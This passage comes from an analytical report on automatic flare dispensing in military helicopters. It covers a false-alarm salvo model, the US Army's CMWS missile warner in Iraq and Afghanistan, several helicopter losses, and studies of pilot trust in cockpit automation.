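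Each salvo becomes more valuable as the flares run out. With one salvo left and five hours still to fly, C rises to about 0.0007 and the threshold to about one in 1,100. Releasing is still right, though only just. As long as the alarms all look the same and the danger stays constant, the aircraft gains nothing by saving a salvo, because the salvo is useful only if another alarm comes before landing, and that alarm will be no more likely to be real than this one.

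This conclusion does not depend on the attack rate, the least certain input. If attacks were ten times rarer, only one alarm in ten thousand would be real, but the flares saved by ignoring an alarm would also be ten times less likely to be needed against a missile later, so both sides of the rule would fall by the same factor.

The calculation also shows when it is useful to let the crew veto a release. With full dispensers, a veto is justified only by evidence that is at least 20 times more likely with a false alarm than with a real missile. Seeing friendly troops fire a rocket might be strong enough evidence, but a general suspicion of the missile warner would not be. When only one salvo is left, even a slight reason to doubt the alarm is enough. A veto is therefore most useful when few flares remain, provided the pilot has time to make it before the missile arrives.

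This calculation counts only the lost flares as the cost of a false alarm. If a false release can also start a fire or reveal the aircraft's position, C should include that harm too. If one alarm in a thousand is real, releasing flares is still worthwhile as long as the total cost of a false release is below roughly 1/1,200 of the cost of losing the aircraft and the people in it. Flares released over open country probably meet this condition easily, but a weapon that might kill someone by mistake would need a far more reliable alarm.

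### How far to trust the figures

Hovland checked the formulas by simulating missions in steps of a thousandth of an hour, with much higher attack rates so that enough attacks would occur. The averages of 10,000 simulated missions followed the calculated curves closely, which is good evidence that the algebra is right. But the simulation rests on the same assumptions as the formulas, so it is not evidence that real missions behave this way.

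The attack rate is the hardest input to estimate. Attacks are rare, crews often fail to notice them, and weapons are hard to tell apart in combat. Hovland doubts that even a major campaign would supply enough data. The chance of surviving without countermeasures is also uncertain, because it depends on the gunner's skill almost as much as on the missile, and people are reluctant to measure it.

The choice of five flares depends heavily on the hypothetical effectiveness figures. If a two-flare salvo worked 90% of the time instead of 75%, it would be as effective as the five-flare salvo against each missile and the flares would last longer, so two would be the better choice. The general conclusion that false alarms make large salvos less attractive is much more reliable than any particular number.

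The model also treats attacks as independent, so it cannot represent several gunners firing at one aircraft together, which may happen especially if the aircraft carries someone important. It assumes a large supply of missiles. Hovland considers a hundred or more enough, but the Poisson distribution would no longer fit well with fewer than ten. The model leaves out misfires and dispensers loaded with several types of flare.

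Hovland also expects more false alarms over industrial areas and at high altitude. A more general version of the model lets the rates of false alarms and real attacks vary along the planned route, so it can describe a flight to a dangerous airfield that first crosses a safe city with many sources of false alarms. The argument against waiting no longer holds on such a flight. A salvo saved over the city is more likely to be used against a real missile at the airfield, so the crew may be better off using small salvos over the city, or even disconnecting the warner there.

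### Changing the salvo during the flight

The model also keeps the salvo size constant throughout the mission. Hovland suspected that equal salvos might be best when the rates are constant, but had no proof. He suggested comparing six salvos of five with a series such as 8, 7, 6, 4, 3 and 2.

With the inputs from the five-hour example, larger salvos become better as the flight nears its end. If all 30 flares remain with half an hour to go, salvos of 15 give a risk about a third lower than salvos of five. With ten minutes to go, releasing all 30 at the first alarm is better still, because so little time is left for another alarm that saving flares has almost no value.

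Mathematicians have studied a related puzzle, the bomber problem, since Klinger and Brown posed it in 1968. A bomber with limited ammunition meets enemies at random and must decide how much to fire at each. Bartroff, Goldstein and Samuel-Cahn (2010), in *The Spend-It-All Region and Small Time Results for the Continuous Bomber Problem*, proved that the bomber should sometimes fire everything at once. In the simplest case, where any enemy that survives the bomber's fire always destroys it, the condition is

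x ≤ log(1 + 1/t)

Here x is the remaining ammunition, t is the average number of enemies still to come, and log is the natural logarithm. Ammunition is measured in units that each cut the enemy's chance of survival to about 37% of what it was. The limit rises as t shrinks, so a bomber near the end of its mission should fire a larger stock at once. Every enemy in this problem is real, so it leaves out the false alarms that dominate Hovland's results, but the best amount to fire still depends on both the time and the ammunition left.

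That dependence can be irregular. In the original problem, a bomber with 87 missiles left does best to fire 17, but with 88 left it should fire only 16. Weber, in *Unsolved Problems in OR*, a web page at the University of Cambridge, reports that this is one of 41 such cases Takashi Kamihigashi found in 2016 with an exhaustive computer search. For decades, nobody had been able to prove or disprove the seemingly obvious claim that a bomber with more ammunition should never fire less of it.

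A dispenser that recalculated the best salvo at each alarm would also have to work fast. Randleff built a mathematical model for rationing countermeasures in a fighter and solved it exactly, but the software was too slow for a system that must advise the pilot within a fraction of a second. Randleff then used a faster search method that does not guarantee the best answer. For a simple case like Hovland's, planners could presumably work out the salvo sizes before take-off and store them by time and flares remaining.

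## A missile warner in Iraq, withdrawn for false alarms and then restored

In 2005, the US Army sent a new missile warner, the AN/AAR-57 Common Missile Warning System (CMWS), to the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. The CMWS detects missiles with ultraviolet sensors and automatically commands the dispenser to release flares. In Hovland's model, a false alarm only wastes a salvo, but false alarms from the CMWS led the Army to stop using it altogether. The Army restored the system after giving more training, and by 2010 more than a thousand of its aircraft carried one.

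### The Chinook shot down in November 2003

On 2 November 2003, a shoulder-fired missile brought down an Illinois National Guard Chinook that was taking soldiers to Baghdad at the start of their leave. Flight International reported 15 dead and 20 wounded, while PBS NewsHour's *U.S. Helicopter Shot Down in Iraq, 16 Dead, 20 Wounded* (2003) put the dead at 16.

Two days later, Senators Dick Durbin and Tom Harkin wrote to Defence Secretary Donald Rumsfeld that the helicopter might have had no missile warner or flare dispenser. Durbin had heard from military sources that Guard crews from Illinois and Iowa had flown for almost six months without complete defences. Chinooks did not come with this equipment, according to the Associated Press' *Was Downed Helicopter Properly Equipped?* Each unit was supposed to draw it from stock and install it.

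An Army spokesman in Baghdad soon said that the helicopter carried the standard ALQ-156 warner, a pulse-Doppler radar, with a flare dispenser, according to the Associated Press' *US Helicopter Had Standard Defense* (2003). The ALQ-156 triggers the dispenser automatically when it detects a missile, according to the Federation of American Scientists, so the Chinook had automatic flares when the missile hit it. In its statement, the Army did not say whether the warner had detected the missile or whether the dispenser had released any flares. The senators had also raised the possibility that the ALQ-156 worked less well against some shoulder-fired missiles than against others.

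Three years earlier, Congress's auditors had criticised the plan to replace this equipment. GAO's *Electronic Warfare* (2000) describes a new suite with four parts: CMWS, a programmable dispenser, better flares and a laser jammer. The Army did not intend to field any of them until all four were ready, and the laser had delayed production by more than three years. On that schedule, Chinooks outside the special operations forces would have waited until 2012. GAO urged the Army to install the other three parts first, which would cost about $300,000 per helicopter, compared with $1.6 million for the full suite. A cheaper option, at about $175,000, was the warner, dispenser and flares that special operations helicopters already carried. The Pentagon replied that fielding in phases was unnecessary because all four parts were now maturing together.

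GAO's advice might not have saved the Illinois Chinook. GAO proposed fitting the equipment while helicopters were in the factory for rebuilding, and work on the Chinooks began only in fiscal year 2002.

After the loss, the acting secretary of the Army, R.L. Brownlee, called for a plan covering every helicopter in Iraq and Afghanistan, according to Pollachek (2008) in *Aircraft survivability equipment saving lives in war*, an article for the Army's website. Brownlee wanted them to have "the most effective systems we have in development or procurement". That wording included equipment the Army had not finished testing, including CMWS. The Army immediately accelerated production of CMWS and its dispenser.

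### Whether crews had switched off the older warners

Another reason helicopters entered the Iraq war poorly protected was that the older warners "generated so many false alarms that pilots turned them off", according to *Army Force Protection*, a 2006 brief from the Lexington Institute, a US think tank.

If this is true, some crews had working automatic flares and chose not to use them, and the Army had good reason to worry about false alarms before it deployed CMWS. But the brief cites no pilot, unit or report to support the claim, which appears in brackets in an argument for buying a different laser jammer.

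The better-sourced complaints, including Durbin's, concern missing equipment. One came from the *St. Louis Post-Dispatch*, which investigated the Chinooks in December 2003. According to a summary by IRE, an association of investigative journalists, National Guard officials had noticed the lack of essential equipment 18 months before the loss. The problem predated the war. The Department of Defense's 1991 *Report on the Audit of Suppression Systems for the AH-1 Helicopter* found that the Army did not always install missile detectors on its helicopters.

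The Lexington Institute's claim is plausible, since radar warners do raise false alarms and a Chinook's crew can disconnect theirs. But it is hearsay, and much weaker evidence than the record of what happened to CMWS.

### Sixty-eight aircraft and a high false alarm rate

That record comes from the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), whose office reports every year on how new equipment performs. DOT&E's *Advanced Threat Infrared Countermeasures/Common Missile Warning System (ATIRCM/CMWS)* covers the fiscal year that ended in September 2005. By then the Army had halted testing of the laser jammer because it performed so badly. The Army separated the laser from the warner and went ahead with only CMWS and flares, which was close to what GAO had proposed.

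At an aerial cable range in New Mexico in October 2004, testers fired live missiles to see whether CMWS would detect them and alert the dispenser in time. Based on this test, the Army began sending CMWS to combat in January 2005, although the full operational test, meant to show how the system performs in realistic use, was not due until April. A desert cable range is reasonable for measuring detection but poor for discovering false alarms, since most things that can fool an ultraviolet sensor at low altitude are man-made.

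The Army fitted CMWS to 68 aircraft: 13 Chinooks, 50 Black Hawks and five C-12 light transport aeroplanes. The false alarm rate in the theatre was high, and the Army stopped using the system. After giving crews more training, it authorised CMWS again and monitored its performance closely. Meanwhile, the Army and the manufacturer, BAE Systems, hurried to develop new software to deal with the false alarms. From May to August 2005, the Army assessed these changes and adopted a version of the software tailored to the wars then under way. The operational test slipped to the following fiscal year.

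In DOT&E's milder summary of the same events, the Army "temporarily restricted" the warner over "performance concerns" and lifted the restriction after correcting "training issues". The longer account is more specific and probably more accurate, since the Army is unlikely to have needed new software urgently if training had been the whole problem. Neither account includes the false alarm rate, the dates of the withdrawal and return, or the content of the training. The training may have corrected mistakes in how crews used the system, or taught them where to expect false alarms and when to disconnect the warner, but it could not have improved the sensor's ability to distinguish a missile from a fire.

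Judging by Hovland's model, even a bad warner is better than none, so the Army's decision to switch the warner off needs explaining. If a helicopter carries six salvos and has a false alarm every ten minutes, its flares last about an hour, which gives it automatic protection for roughly half of a two-hour flight. Without a warner, the crew would probably miss a missile launch. For withdrawal to make sense, the false alarms must have done harm besides using up flares. They could have distracted crews at low altitude, shown gunners where the helicopter was, started fires, or left no flares to release by hand on the approach to a dangerous landing site. Some of the aircraft may also have had an older warner to fall back on. DOT&E does not explain which of these reasons influenced the Army.

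The drawback of the software fix was that it narrowed the range of missiles CMWS had to recognise to those the Army expected in Iraq and Afghanistan. DOT&E describes the new version as designed to work against "a reduced threat list prioritized for current combat operations". The public account does not explain how this helped with false alarms, but a processor with fewer missile signatures to accept can probably reject more of the harmless things that resemble one.

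Like a mission data file, the new software applied the same decision to every aircraft that used it. A crew in AUTO would have automatic protection against the missiles on the list and possibly much less against others. Whether this trade-off was worthwhile depended on the intelligence about which missiles the insurgents had.

### Approved for two wars

The Army held the postponed operational test in November 2005, on Chinooks and Black Hawks. DOT&E's 2006 report, under the same title, judged CMWS effective and suitable for combat in Iraq and Afghanistan on those helicopters and on the C-12. DOT&E later extended that judgment to the Apache attack helicopter, with limitations specific to that aircraft. In both wars, CMWS offered "significant advantages" over the warner it was replacing. Elsewhere it had "substantial effectiveness limitations", and DOT&E wanted more development and testing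 before the Army used it in any other conflict. The Army approved full-rate production in May 2006.

DOT&E's public summaries stop mentioning false alarms after 2005. The new software may have fixed the problem, or the figures may be only in the classified report on CMWS that DOT&E sent to Congress before the production decision. That report contains the recommended improvements. The public summaries give no detection rate and do not name the missiles on the reduced list.

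Doubts about the list emerged within about a year of the approval. DOT&E's 2007 report said that the threat in Iraq and Afghanistan needed a fresh look in light of reports from Army operations, and it urged the Army to find out quickly whether CMWS had related weaknesses. It also complained that the Army had departed from the approved test plan and had not coordinated its tests on new types of aircraft, so DOT&E might not know a test had taken place. Army officials later said that missile encounters surged in 2008. In November of that year, the Army tested an urgent update to the detection software at a range in Nevada and fielded it the next month, according to DOT&E's 2009 report. DOT&E describes the update only as an improvement against "various threats". It may well have been a response to missiles that the 2005 software handled poorly, though nothing public confirms this.

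| Fiscal year | Aircraft with CMWS | Main development |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | about 68 | Army withdraws CMWS over false alarms, then restores it |
| 2006 | about 500 | DOT&E finds it effective for Iraq and Afghanistan |
| 2007 | about 760 | DOT&E asks the Army to reassess the threat |
| 2009 | about 1,000 | New detection software in service since December 2008 |
| 2010 | 1,097 | Still no version for the full range of threats |

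DOT&E's *ATIRCM QRC/CMWS* records that, by the last of these years, the Army had held no dedicated operational test of CMWS since November 2005. The fleet had grown sixteenfold since the first deployment, and the detection software had changed. Testers depend heavily on computer simulations of the whole engagement, from detection to countermeasure, but the Army had not accredited its own, a gap that DOT&E had mentioned since 2005.

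In the field, CMWS reached 1,155 hours on the Army's reliability measure, against a requirement of 423. The measure presumably counts hours between breakdowns. A warner can run without breaking down and still raise false alarms, so the figure has little bearing on the false-alarm problem of 2005.

### What the combat record can show

The Army is confident that CMWS has saved lives. Colonel Kennedy Jenkins, who ran the Army's aircraft protection programme, told Pollachek in 2008 that "we have many reports of pilots having been saved by their CMWS". More than 500 aircraft with the system were then in the theatre and had flown over 551,000 hours. BAE Systems (2009) announced a million combat hours and cited "multiple saves" in Iraq and Afghanistan. The company's product page, *AN/AAR-57 Common Missile Warning System (CMWS)*, gives a later total of more than 4 million hours.

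These claims come from people with an interest in the system and are not independent of each other. Pollachek was a public affairs officer for the organisation that bought CMWS. FlightGlobal's report that CMWS was successfully protecting helicopters in Iraq relied on BAE Systems and Boeing, which were passing on what the Army had told them. Jenkins gave no figures for missiles, hits or misses. Flying hours show how much the Army used the system, but even a million of them are no evidence that the flares work if nobody fired a missile during that time.

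The Army's more recent statements are no more specific. In May 2026 it announced the retirement of the laser jammer that worked with CMWS on Chinooks. *Army bids farewell to ATIRCM after 16 years of protecting aircrews* (Edwards, 2026) credits the jammer with saving lives in several theatres but describes no particular engagement.

A crew can honestly report a save that never happened. When a crew hears the alarm, sees the flares go and lands safely, the flares may have drawn a missile away. The missile may also have been about to miss anyway, because its gunner fired badly or its seeker failed, or there may have been no missile. These cases look much the same from the cockpit, and at Hovland's illustrative rates false alarms are about a thousand times more common than real attacks. A report of a save therefore needs evidence besides the alarm to be convincing, such as a witness who saw the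 smoke trail, missile debris on the ground, or the sensors' recordings. BAE Systems lists data recording for analysis after a mission among the features of CMWS, so the Army may hold much better evidence than it has published.

Another approach is to look at losses. *Study on Rotorcraft Safety and Survivability* (Couch and Lindell, 2010), the releasable part of a study ordered by Congress, reports that enemy fire in Iraq and Afghanistan destroyed 70 US helicopters and killed 145 people from October 2001 to September 2009. That is 2.31 losses per 100,000 flying hours, about a seventh of the rate in Vietnam.

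This improvement can't be credited to automatic flares, because 94% of the losses in Vietnam were to small arms and automatic weapons, against which flares are useless. Couch and Lindell attribute the improvement to tougher helicopters, better tactics and more flying at night, when gunners have trouble seeing their target. In the later wars, small arms caused only 31% of losses. Shoulder-fired missiles and unguided rockets, including rocket-propelled grenades, caused most of the rest, and flares don't work against the rockets either. Five days after the Chinook was lost, a Black Hawk was brought down near Tikrit, probably by a rocket-propelled grenade, and all six soldiers aboard were killed.

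The figures allow a rough check on Hovland's inputs. About 48 helicopters were lost to enemy weapons other than small arms in 3.03 million flying hours, or one per 63,000 hours. In Hovland's five-flare example, an aircraft that never ran out of flares would be lost about once in 17,500 hours. The real rate was less than a third of that, even though the 48 include losses to rockets and many of the helicopters flew without CMWS. Either missile attacks were much rarer than Hovland's one per 2,000 hours, or aircraft survived them more often. If attacks were rarer, an even smaller share of alarms was real, unless false alarms were rarer too.

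Nobody can use the published figures to compare helicopters that carried CMWS with those that did not, because that would require knowing which weapon the enemy used in each attack and what the helicopter carried. Couch and Lindell explain that some of the detailed data is classified, and that they could publish the totals because these do not link the aircraft, the event and the weapon. A simple before-and-after comparison would not isolate the effect of CMWS either, since the insurgents' weapons and the Army's tactics were changing at the same time.

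Individual losses are hard to interpret for similar reasons. Between 20 January and 2 February 2007, the Army lost a Black Hawk and two Apaches in Iraq, and 16 soldiers were killed. *Investigators Studying Latest Army Helo Cases to Prevent Future Incidents* (Miles, 2007) reported that month that all Army aircraft deployed to the wars already had CMWS. The losses were not clear evidence that the warner had failed, because investigators did not yet know which weapons had hit the helicopters. They were examining the smallest fragments from the crash sites to find out.

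Senior officers who had every reason to know the classified record did not consider the problem solved. In March 2006, Brigadier General Stephen Mundt, who directed the Army's aviation task force, told an industry meeting that 56 Americans had died because the Army had not put the equipment on its aircraft soon enough. The claim shows strong confidence in the equipment, although how he arrived at 56 is not public. Four years later, he wrote in the Joint Aircraft Survivability Program Office's magazine for specialists (2010) that CMWS and its dispenser offered "admirable capability" against heat-seeking missiles, but that countermeasures were "never 100%" effective and the problem remained open after more than 15 years of work.

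Automatic flares probably saved some crews in Iraq and Afghanistan. The tests included live missiles, DOT&E found the system effective there, and the Army kept buying it after early problems. But the public evidence is not enough to estimate how many crews it saved or how often it failed.

### The Lynx over Basra

On 6 May 2006, a single shoulder-fired missile hit a Royal Navy Lynx, XZ614, about 15 minutes into a reconnaissance flight over Basra, killing all five people on board. FlightGlobal (2007) reported that the British Board of Inquiry concluded the gunner had probably fired from the extreme range of the weapon. Intelligence before the flight had pointed to small arms as the main danger and had not suggested that anyone in the area had such missiles.

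The Lynx had a defensive aids system, but the Ministry of Defence withheld the details of how it performed. The range was so long that a lack of time is unlikely to explain the loss. Outsiders cannot tell whether the warner detected the missile, whether it triggered any countermeasure, or whether a countermeasure failed to divert the missile. The ministry has good reason for the secrecy, because an account of what went wrong could help future attackers.

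The board investigating the crash warned that it might "prove impossible to identify conclusively the status of all critical aircraft systems". The missile had exploded near the rear electrical bay, and the wreckage burned for about 45 minutes, according to the Aviation Safety Network's user-submitted entry on the crash. The helicopter also had no recorder built to survive a crash.

In a statement reprinted by DefenceTalk (2007), Adam Ingram, the armed forces minister, told Parliament that the ministry had acted on all seven of the board's recommendations. He declined to describe the actions, to protect the security of the forces. One recommendation, which became public, was to fit all British military aircraft with crash-resistant recorders for flight data or cockpit sound. The board estimated that a recorder on the Lynx would have given commanders in Iraq some answers within days instead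 of weeks.

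## Why pilots accept automatic action

After the US Army restored the Common Missile Warning System (CMWS) in 2005, helicopter crews flew with a system that had recently raised many false alarms and could still release flares automatically. Research on pilots and automation suggests several reasons why a crew might accept this, but most of that research concerns other automatic systems, and some of the best-controlled studies used students.

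### Six levels of authority

In the late 1990s, the UK Ministry of Defence paid for the Cognitive Cockpit, a simulator of a single-seat fast jet. Its computer estimated how busy the pilot was from brain signals, heart rate, eye movements and use of the controls, and could take over tasks when the pilot was overloaded.

*From Safety Net to Augmented Cognition*, a 2002 symposium paper by Taylor, Brown and Dickson, describes an older proposal behind this work, a "safety net" that would take control from a pilot who had blacked out or become disoriented and hand it back afterwards. Pilots gave the idea guarded support. They doubted that it would be reliable enough or useful in combat, and the need to override the pilot "proved hard to sell".

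The Cognitive Cockpit team avoided this problem by having the pilot set the limits. Under their scheme, called PACT (pilot authorisation and control of tasks), the pilot makes a "contract" with the computer for each task at one of six levels.

| Level | Name | Computer | Pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Automatic | Acts | Can interrupt |
| 4 | Direct support | Announces an action, then carries it out | Can revoke it first |
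| 3 | In support | Advises, and acts if authorised | Authorises each action |
| 2 | Advisory | Advises | Decides and acts |
| 1 | At call | Advises only on request | Decides and acts |
| 0 | Commanded | Does nothing | Does everything |

Pilots can choose the levels while planning the mission or change them in flight. They can also agree in advance on rules for when the computer changes the levels.

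The important boundary is between levels 3 and 4, because it determines what happens if the pilot does nothing. If the pilot is too busy to answer, a level 3 system releases no flares, while a level 4 system releases them unless the pilot objects. In the contractor's account of the ALE-47, semi-automatic mode corresponds to level 3 and automatic mode to level 5. The dispenser has no equivalent of level 4, presumably because waiting for the pilot to object would delay the flares too long.

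The levels that Taylor and colleagues give for the defensive aids come from a script the team wrote for a demonstration in March 2001, so they are not evidence of what pilots prefer. A test pilot flew the script repeatedly. When a missile radar picks up the aircraft, jamming is at level 3, the evasive turn is at level 2 and chaff starts at level 5. Nine seconds later a missile is approaching, and the computer releases flares and begins to evade at level 5. The pilot, who is looking down and trying to restart a failed chaff dispenser, has not noticed the missile. The script therefore gives the computer more authority as time runs out, although a later passage lists the planned level for both flares and evasion as 3.

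One rule in the script fits Hovland's model, in which a veto is worth more when few salvos are left. If less than 30% of the chaff remains, the automation level can drop from 5 to 4, where the computer announces the release and the pilot can cancel it. The veto is practical here because the aircraft is responding to a radar and nobody has fired yet.

Another rule works in the opposite direction, raising flares from level 3 to level 4 when the computer infers that the pilot is under stress. The pilot agrees to this before take-off, and can see the change on the display and reverse it. But the pilot's silence now has a different effect than it had a minute earlier, and a pilot under that much stress may not realize this.

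*Empathetic Avionics* (Adams, 2005), a trade magazine article, reports that six pilots later flew six air-to-ground missions each in the simulator. They could choose their levels of automation beforehand, and activating the defensive aids suite was among the tasks they could give the computer. The article does not report what they chose, which would be the most direct evidence of what pilots are willing to delegate. The project's lead scientist thought that the automation had improved survivability but that more trials were needed to confirm it.

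An American version of the simulator kept the six levels. In *The Cognitive Cockpit*, Kollmorgen, Schmorrow and colleagues (2005) explain that each pilot should be able to negotiate the arrangement, because pilots differ and the same pilot flies different missions. In their example for flares, a missile is in the air and the pilot is searching the sky for it. The computer says "Deploy Flares" aloud because the pilot would probably miss a message on a screen, but the pilot still decides whether to release them. In a US Navy experiment that Adams describes, pilots also had to approve every intervention, even the "automated" release of chaff. Both arrangements gave pilots more control over each release than the ALE-47's automatic mode does.

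### Complying with an alarm and relying on silence

A person who works with an alarm must decide whether to act on it when it sounds (compliance) and whether to get on with other work while it is silent (reliance). A helicopter pilot complies with a missile warner by releasing flares, and relies on it by not searching the ground for launches.

In principle, false alarms should reduce only compliance (acting on an alarm), and missed detections should reduce only reliance (trusting that there is no threat when the warner is silent). If a warner never misses a missile but often raises false alarms, a pilot has reason to doubt its alarms somewhat but can still fully trust its silence.

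Dixon, Wickens and McCarley tested whether people behave this way in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2006; journal article 2007). Thirty-two students at the University of Illinois used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a gauge, and pressed a key if its reading left a safe range. Reading the gauge took some mental arithmetic. Each student did 80 scored trials of 30 seconds, and the gauge went out of range in half of them.

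The students worked in four groups of eight. One group had no alarm and one had a perfect alarm. The third group's alarm caught all 40 failures but also sounded on 32 of the 40 normal trials. The fourth group's alarm never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures. Both faulty alarms were therefore right in 60% of trials. The experimenters told the students beforehand which kind of error to expect.

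| Alarm | Tracking error before any failure or alarm | Accuracy on the gauge (d′) | Time to respond to a failure | Time to respond after a true alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 131 | 3.03 | 0.82 s | – |
| Perfect | 98 | 3.20 | 0.42 s | 0.41 s |
| False alarms | 243 | 2.04 | 1.91 s | 1.69 s |
| Misses | 182 | 2.61 | 0.88 s | 0.37 s |

(The measure d′ shows how well a person tells failures from normal readings, and higher is better. The report's text swaps the first two tracking figures, which would contradict its own finding that the perfect alarm probably helped.)

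As the theory predicts, students with the miss-prone alarm tracked the target worse because they kept checking the gauge, but when the alarm sounded, they responded as fast as students with a perfect one.

False alarms hurt students' performance both when the alarm sounded and when it was silent. Students took about four times as long to respond to a true alarm, probably because they double-checked the gauge first, yet they still accepted about a third of the false ones. While the alarm was silent, they tracked the target much worse than students with the perfect alarm, although theirs never failed to sound when it should have. They did worse on the gauge than students who had no alarm. The difference in tracking between the two faulty alarms (243 against 182) was small enough to be due to chance.

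Dixon and colleagues offer three possible explanations. Frequent alarms may simply be distracting. False alarms are more noticeable than misses, and annoying, so people may decide that the whole system is bad without separating the two kinds of error. Or people may look at the gauge during the quiet periods to judge the next alarm faster. The researchers could not distinguish between these explanations from their experiment.

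Earlier evidence pointed the same way. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues tracked people's eyes while they flew simulated drones with alarms that were 100% or 60% reliable. When false alarms were frequent, people looked more at the instruments the alarms were based on and less at their other tasks, though the study was too small to be conclusive.

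In the student experiment, the extra delay was about 1.3 seconds. A crew that releases flares by hand has at most about 2.5 seconds to respond to a missile fired from 2 km, so the same hesitation would use up about half of that time. Automatic mode removes the hesitation because the dispenser acts on every warning. Distrust can still do harm if the crew disconnects the warner or the pilot is distracted by looking for missiles.

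The numbers themselves should not be applied to aircraft. More than half of the alarms in the false-alarm group were real, compared with about one in a thousand at Hovland's illustrative rates. The students also had at least 18 seconds to respond and a gauge to check, and they were not under missile attack.

### F-16 pilots and automatic ground collision avoidance

The best field evidence comes from the US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS), which briefly takes control of an F-16 and pulls it up when it is about to hit the ground. Pilots fly working aircraft into the ground when they are disoriented, distracted or unconscious.

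The Air Force had been developing the system since 1983 or earlier, and pilots fiercely resisted it even though it could save their lives, according to *Distrust of Automation* (2021), an Australian Society of Air Safety Investigators presentation with slides dated 2017. By then the Air Force had installed the system on its F-16s and counted four confirmed saves. The first was an F-16 in Syria, according to Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems*.

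Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2016), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, studied the test pilots who flew the system during development. The pilots' trust depended on engineers getting rid of nuisance activations (pull-ups when the aircraft was in no danger), on the manoeuvre resembling what a pilot would have done, and on training that let them see for themselves that the system was reliable. This case study is good evidence that unwanted activations worried the test pilots, but it cannot measure how much each one reduces trust.

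*Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, by Koltai, Ho and colleagues, examined how culture, organisation and the system's capabilities affected test pilots' trust. Test pilots are unusual because they know the engineers and can get faults fixed, so researchers also surveyed 142 operational Air Force fighter pilots online. These pilots' trust in the system was related to their own characteristics, what they had learned about the system, and the situation. A single survey cannot establish whether the system's successes raised trust or pilots who already trusted it paid more attention to its successes.

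ASASI credits the change in attitude to long rounds of pilot interviews and surveys, repeated redesign, and making the system visible and its workings transparent. These efforts coincided with the first saves, so nobody can say how much each factor contributed.

Unwanted activations are easier to prevent in Auto-GCAS than in a missile warner. The ground doesn't move, and the computer can compare the aircraft's path with a stored map, so engineers can come close to eliminating unwanted activations. With a missile warner, they have to trade false alarms against late or missed detections. Crews would not trust automatic flares if trust required a near-perfect record, yet many crews fly with them. This suggests either that crews tolerate more false alarms from a dispenser than from a system that moves the aircraft, or that their acceptance depends less on trust.

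In a study of fighter pilots and drones, an unreliable drone added to the pilots' workload but did not make them distrust similar drones. Lyons told PsyPost, in *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics*, that this was one study and needed repeating. If the result holds for missile warners, crews who had stopped trusting an older model could still have judged CMWS on its own performance.

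### Which reasons apply to flares

Crews might accept automatic flares because they have no time to act, their own lives are at stake, a mistake does little harm, they can switch the system off, or they have seen it work. None of these studies tested any of the five reasons with flares, so all are inferences to some degree, though some are much better supported than others.

Lack of time is the most obvious reason. A missile fired at short range leaves so little time to respond that crews have a strong reason to delegate, but this doesn't show that they delegate for that reason. Showing that would require an experiment that varies the time available and records when pilots choose to hand over the task, and none of the experiments above did this. Pilots also have reasons to delegate that have little to do with speed. *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, a paper from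 January 2026, concerns autopilots that would manoeuvre a fighter so that its pilot can manage other combat tasks. Such an autopilot would free the pilot's attention, and it would have control for much longer than a flare release takes.

Concern for their own survival does not by itself explain why pilots accept automatic action. F-16 pilots resisted Auto-GCAS for years while their lives were at stake, so the danger cannot be what changed their minds. ASASI also discusses the crash of a UH-60M Black Hawk that killed seven Marines and four Louisiana Guardsmen, and asks why there was such reluctance to use automation. Danger may even make pilots more reluctant to give up control. But it probably makes the system's mistakes easier to forgive, because the flares protect the same people who put up with the false alarms.

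The idea that people tolerate more errors when each one does less harm has better support, though it is still indirect. In Hovland's model, a wasted salvo does very little harm. A nuisance pull-up is more serious because it takes control of the aircraft from the pilot at low altitude, and test pilots wanted such pull-ups eliminated. This comparison fits the idea, but it covers only two systems, which differ in many other ways. The student experiment also suggests a limit. A false alarm there required only a look at a gauge, yet enough of them left people worse off than having no alarm. An automatic release still interrupts the crew, even though it spares them a decision.

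The Cognitive Cockpit team considered it essential for pilots to keep authority over critical functions, and designed the whole scheme around this principle after the trouble with the safety net. That judgement came from working closely with pilots, but the team did not compare pilots' willingness to accept automatic action with and without an off switch. An off switch also reassures a crew only if they can use it, as some crews in Iraq may have done with their older warning systems.

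Seeing the system succeed is the reason with the most evidence behind it, from the test pilots' training and from the change in attitude as Auto-GCAS entered service, but it is also the reason that applies least well to automatic dispensing. The recorded flight path can show that an aircraft was about to hit the ground when Auto-GCAS pulled it up, whereas after a flare release the crew often cannot tell whether there was a missile. At Hovland's rates, a pilot who flies 500 hours would see about 250 false alarms and have roughly a one in five chance of facing an attack. Most pilots would therefore never see the system respond correctly to a real attack, even if leaving it on was the right choice every time.

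Crews therefore probably accept automatic flares mainly because of the time limit, the minor consequences of a release, and what instructors and testers tell them. If so, their acceptance depends less on their own experience than it does with Auto-GCAS. Frequent false alarms, like those with CMWS, could then weaken it fairly easily, and training would be a sensible remedy.

### Whether crews have a choice

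All of this assumes that the crew chooses the mode, but commanders may order it. The Chinook manual's instruction to select a mode "as required" allows for that, and a unit may include automatic mode in its standard checklist for flying near an enemy. A pilot may follow that checklist without being convinced that automatic mode is a good idea. Auto-GCAS pilots were in a similar position, because the Air Force decided to install the system and they had to learn to trust it afterward.

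Many aircraft fly with automatic flares, but this is weak evidence of what their crews think. Crews who were free to choose would provide better evidence, for example through recordings of which mode they selected and when they disconnected the warner, or through anonymous questionnaires.

In 2019, Black Hawk crews from Fort Hood in Texas tested a laser jammer called Common Infrared Countermeasures (CIRCM) in Alabama. They flew eight missions, which produced more than 40 hours of test data, while equipment on the ground simulated missile attacks. *Black Hawk aviation crews test new Army aircraft survivability system* (Rubio, 2019), an Army press release, reports that the crews filled in surveys after the missions on the system's strengths and weaknesses, but it does not give their answers. It quotes one pilot, who liked having another countermeasure against infrared threats, but a pilot named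 in an Army publication is unlikely to say that he would rather switch the system off.

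## Laser jammers that act before the alarm is confirmed

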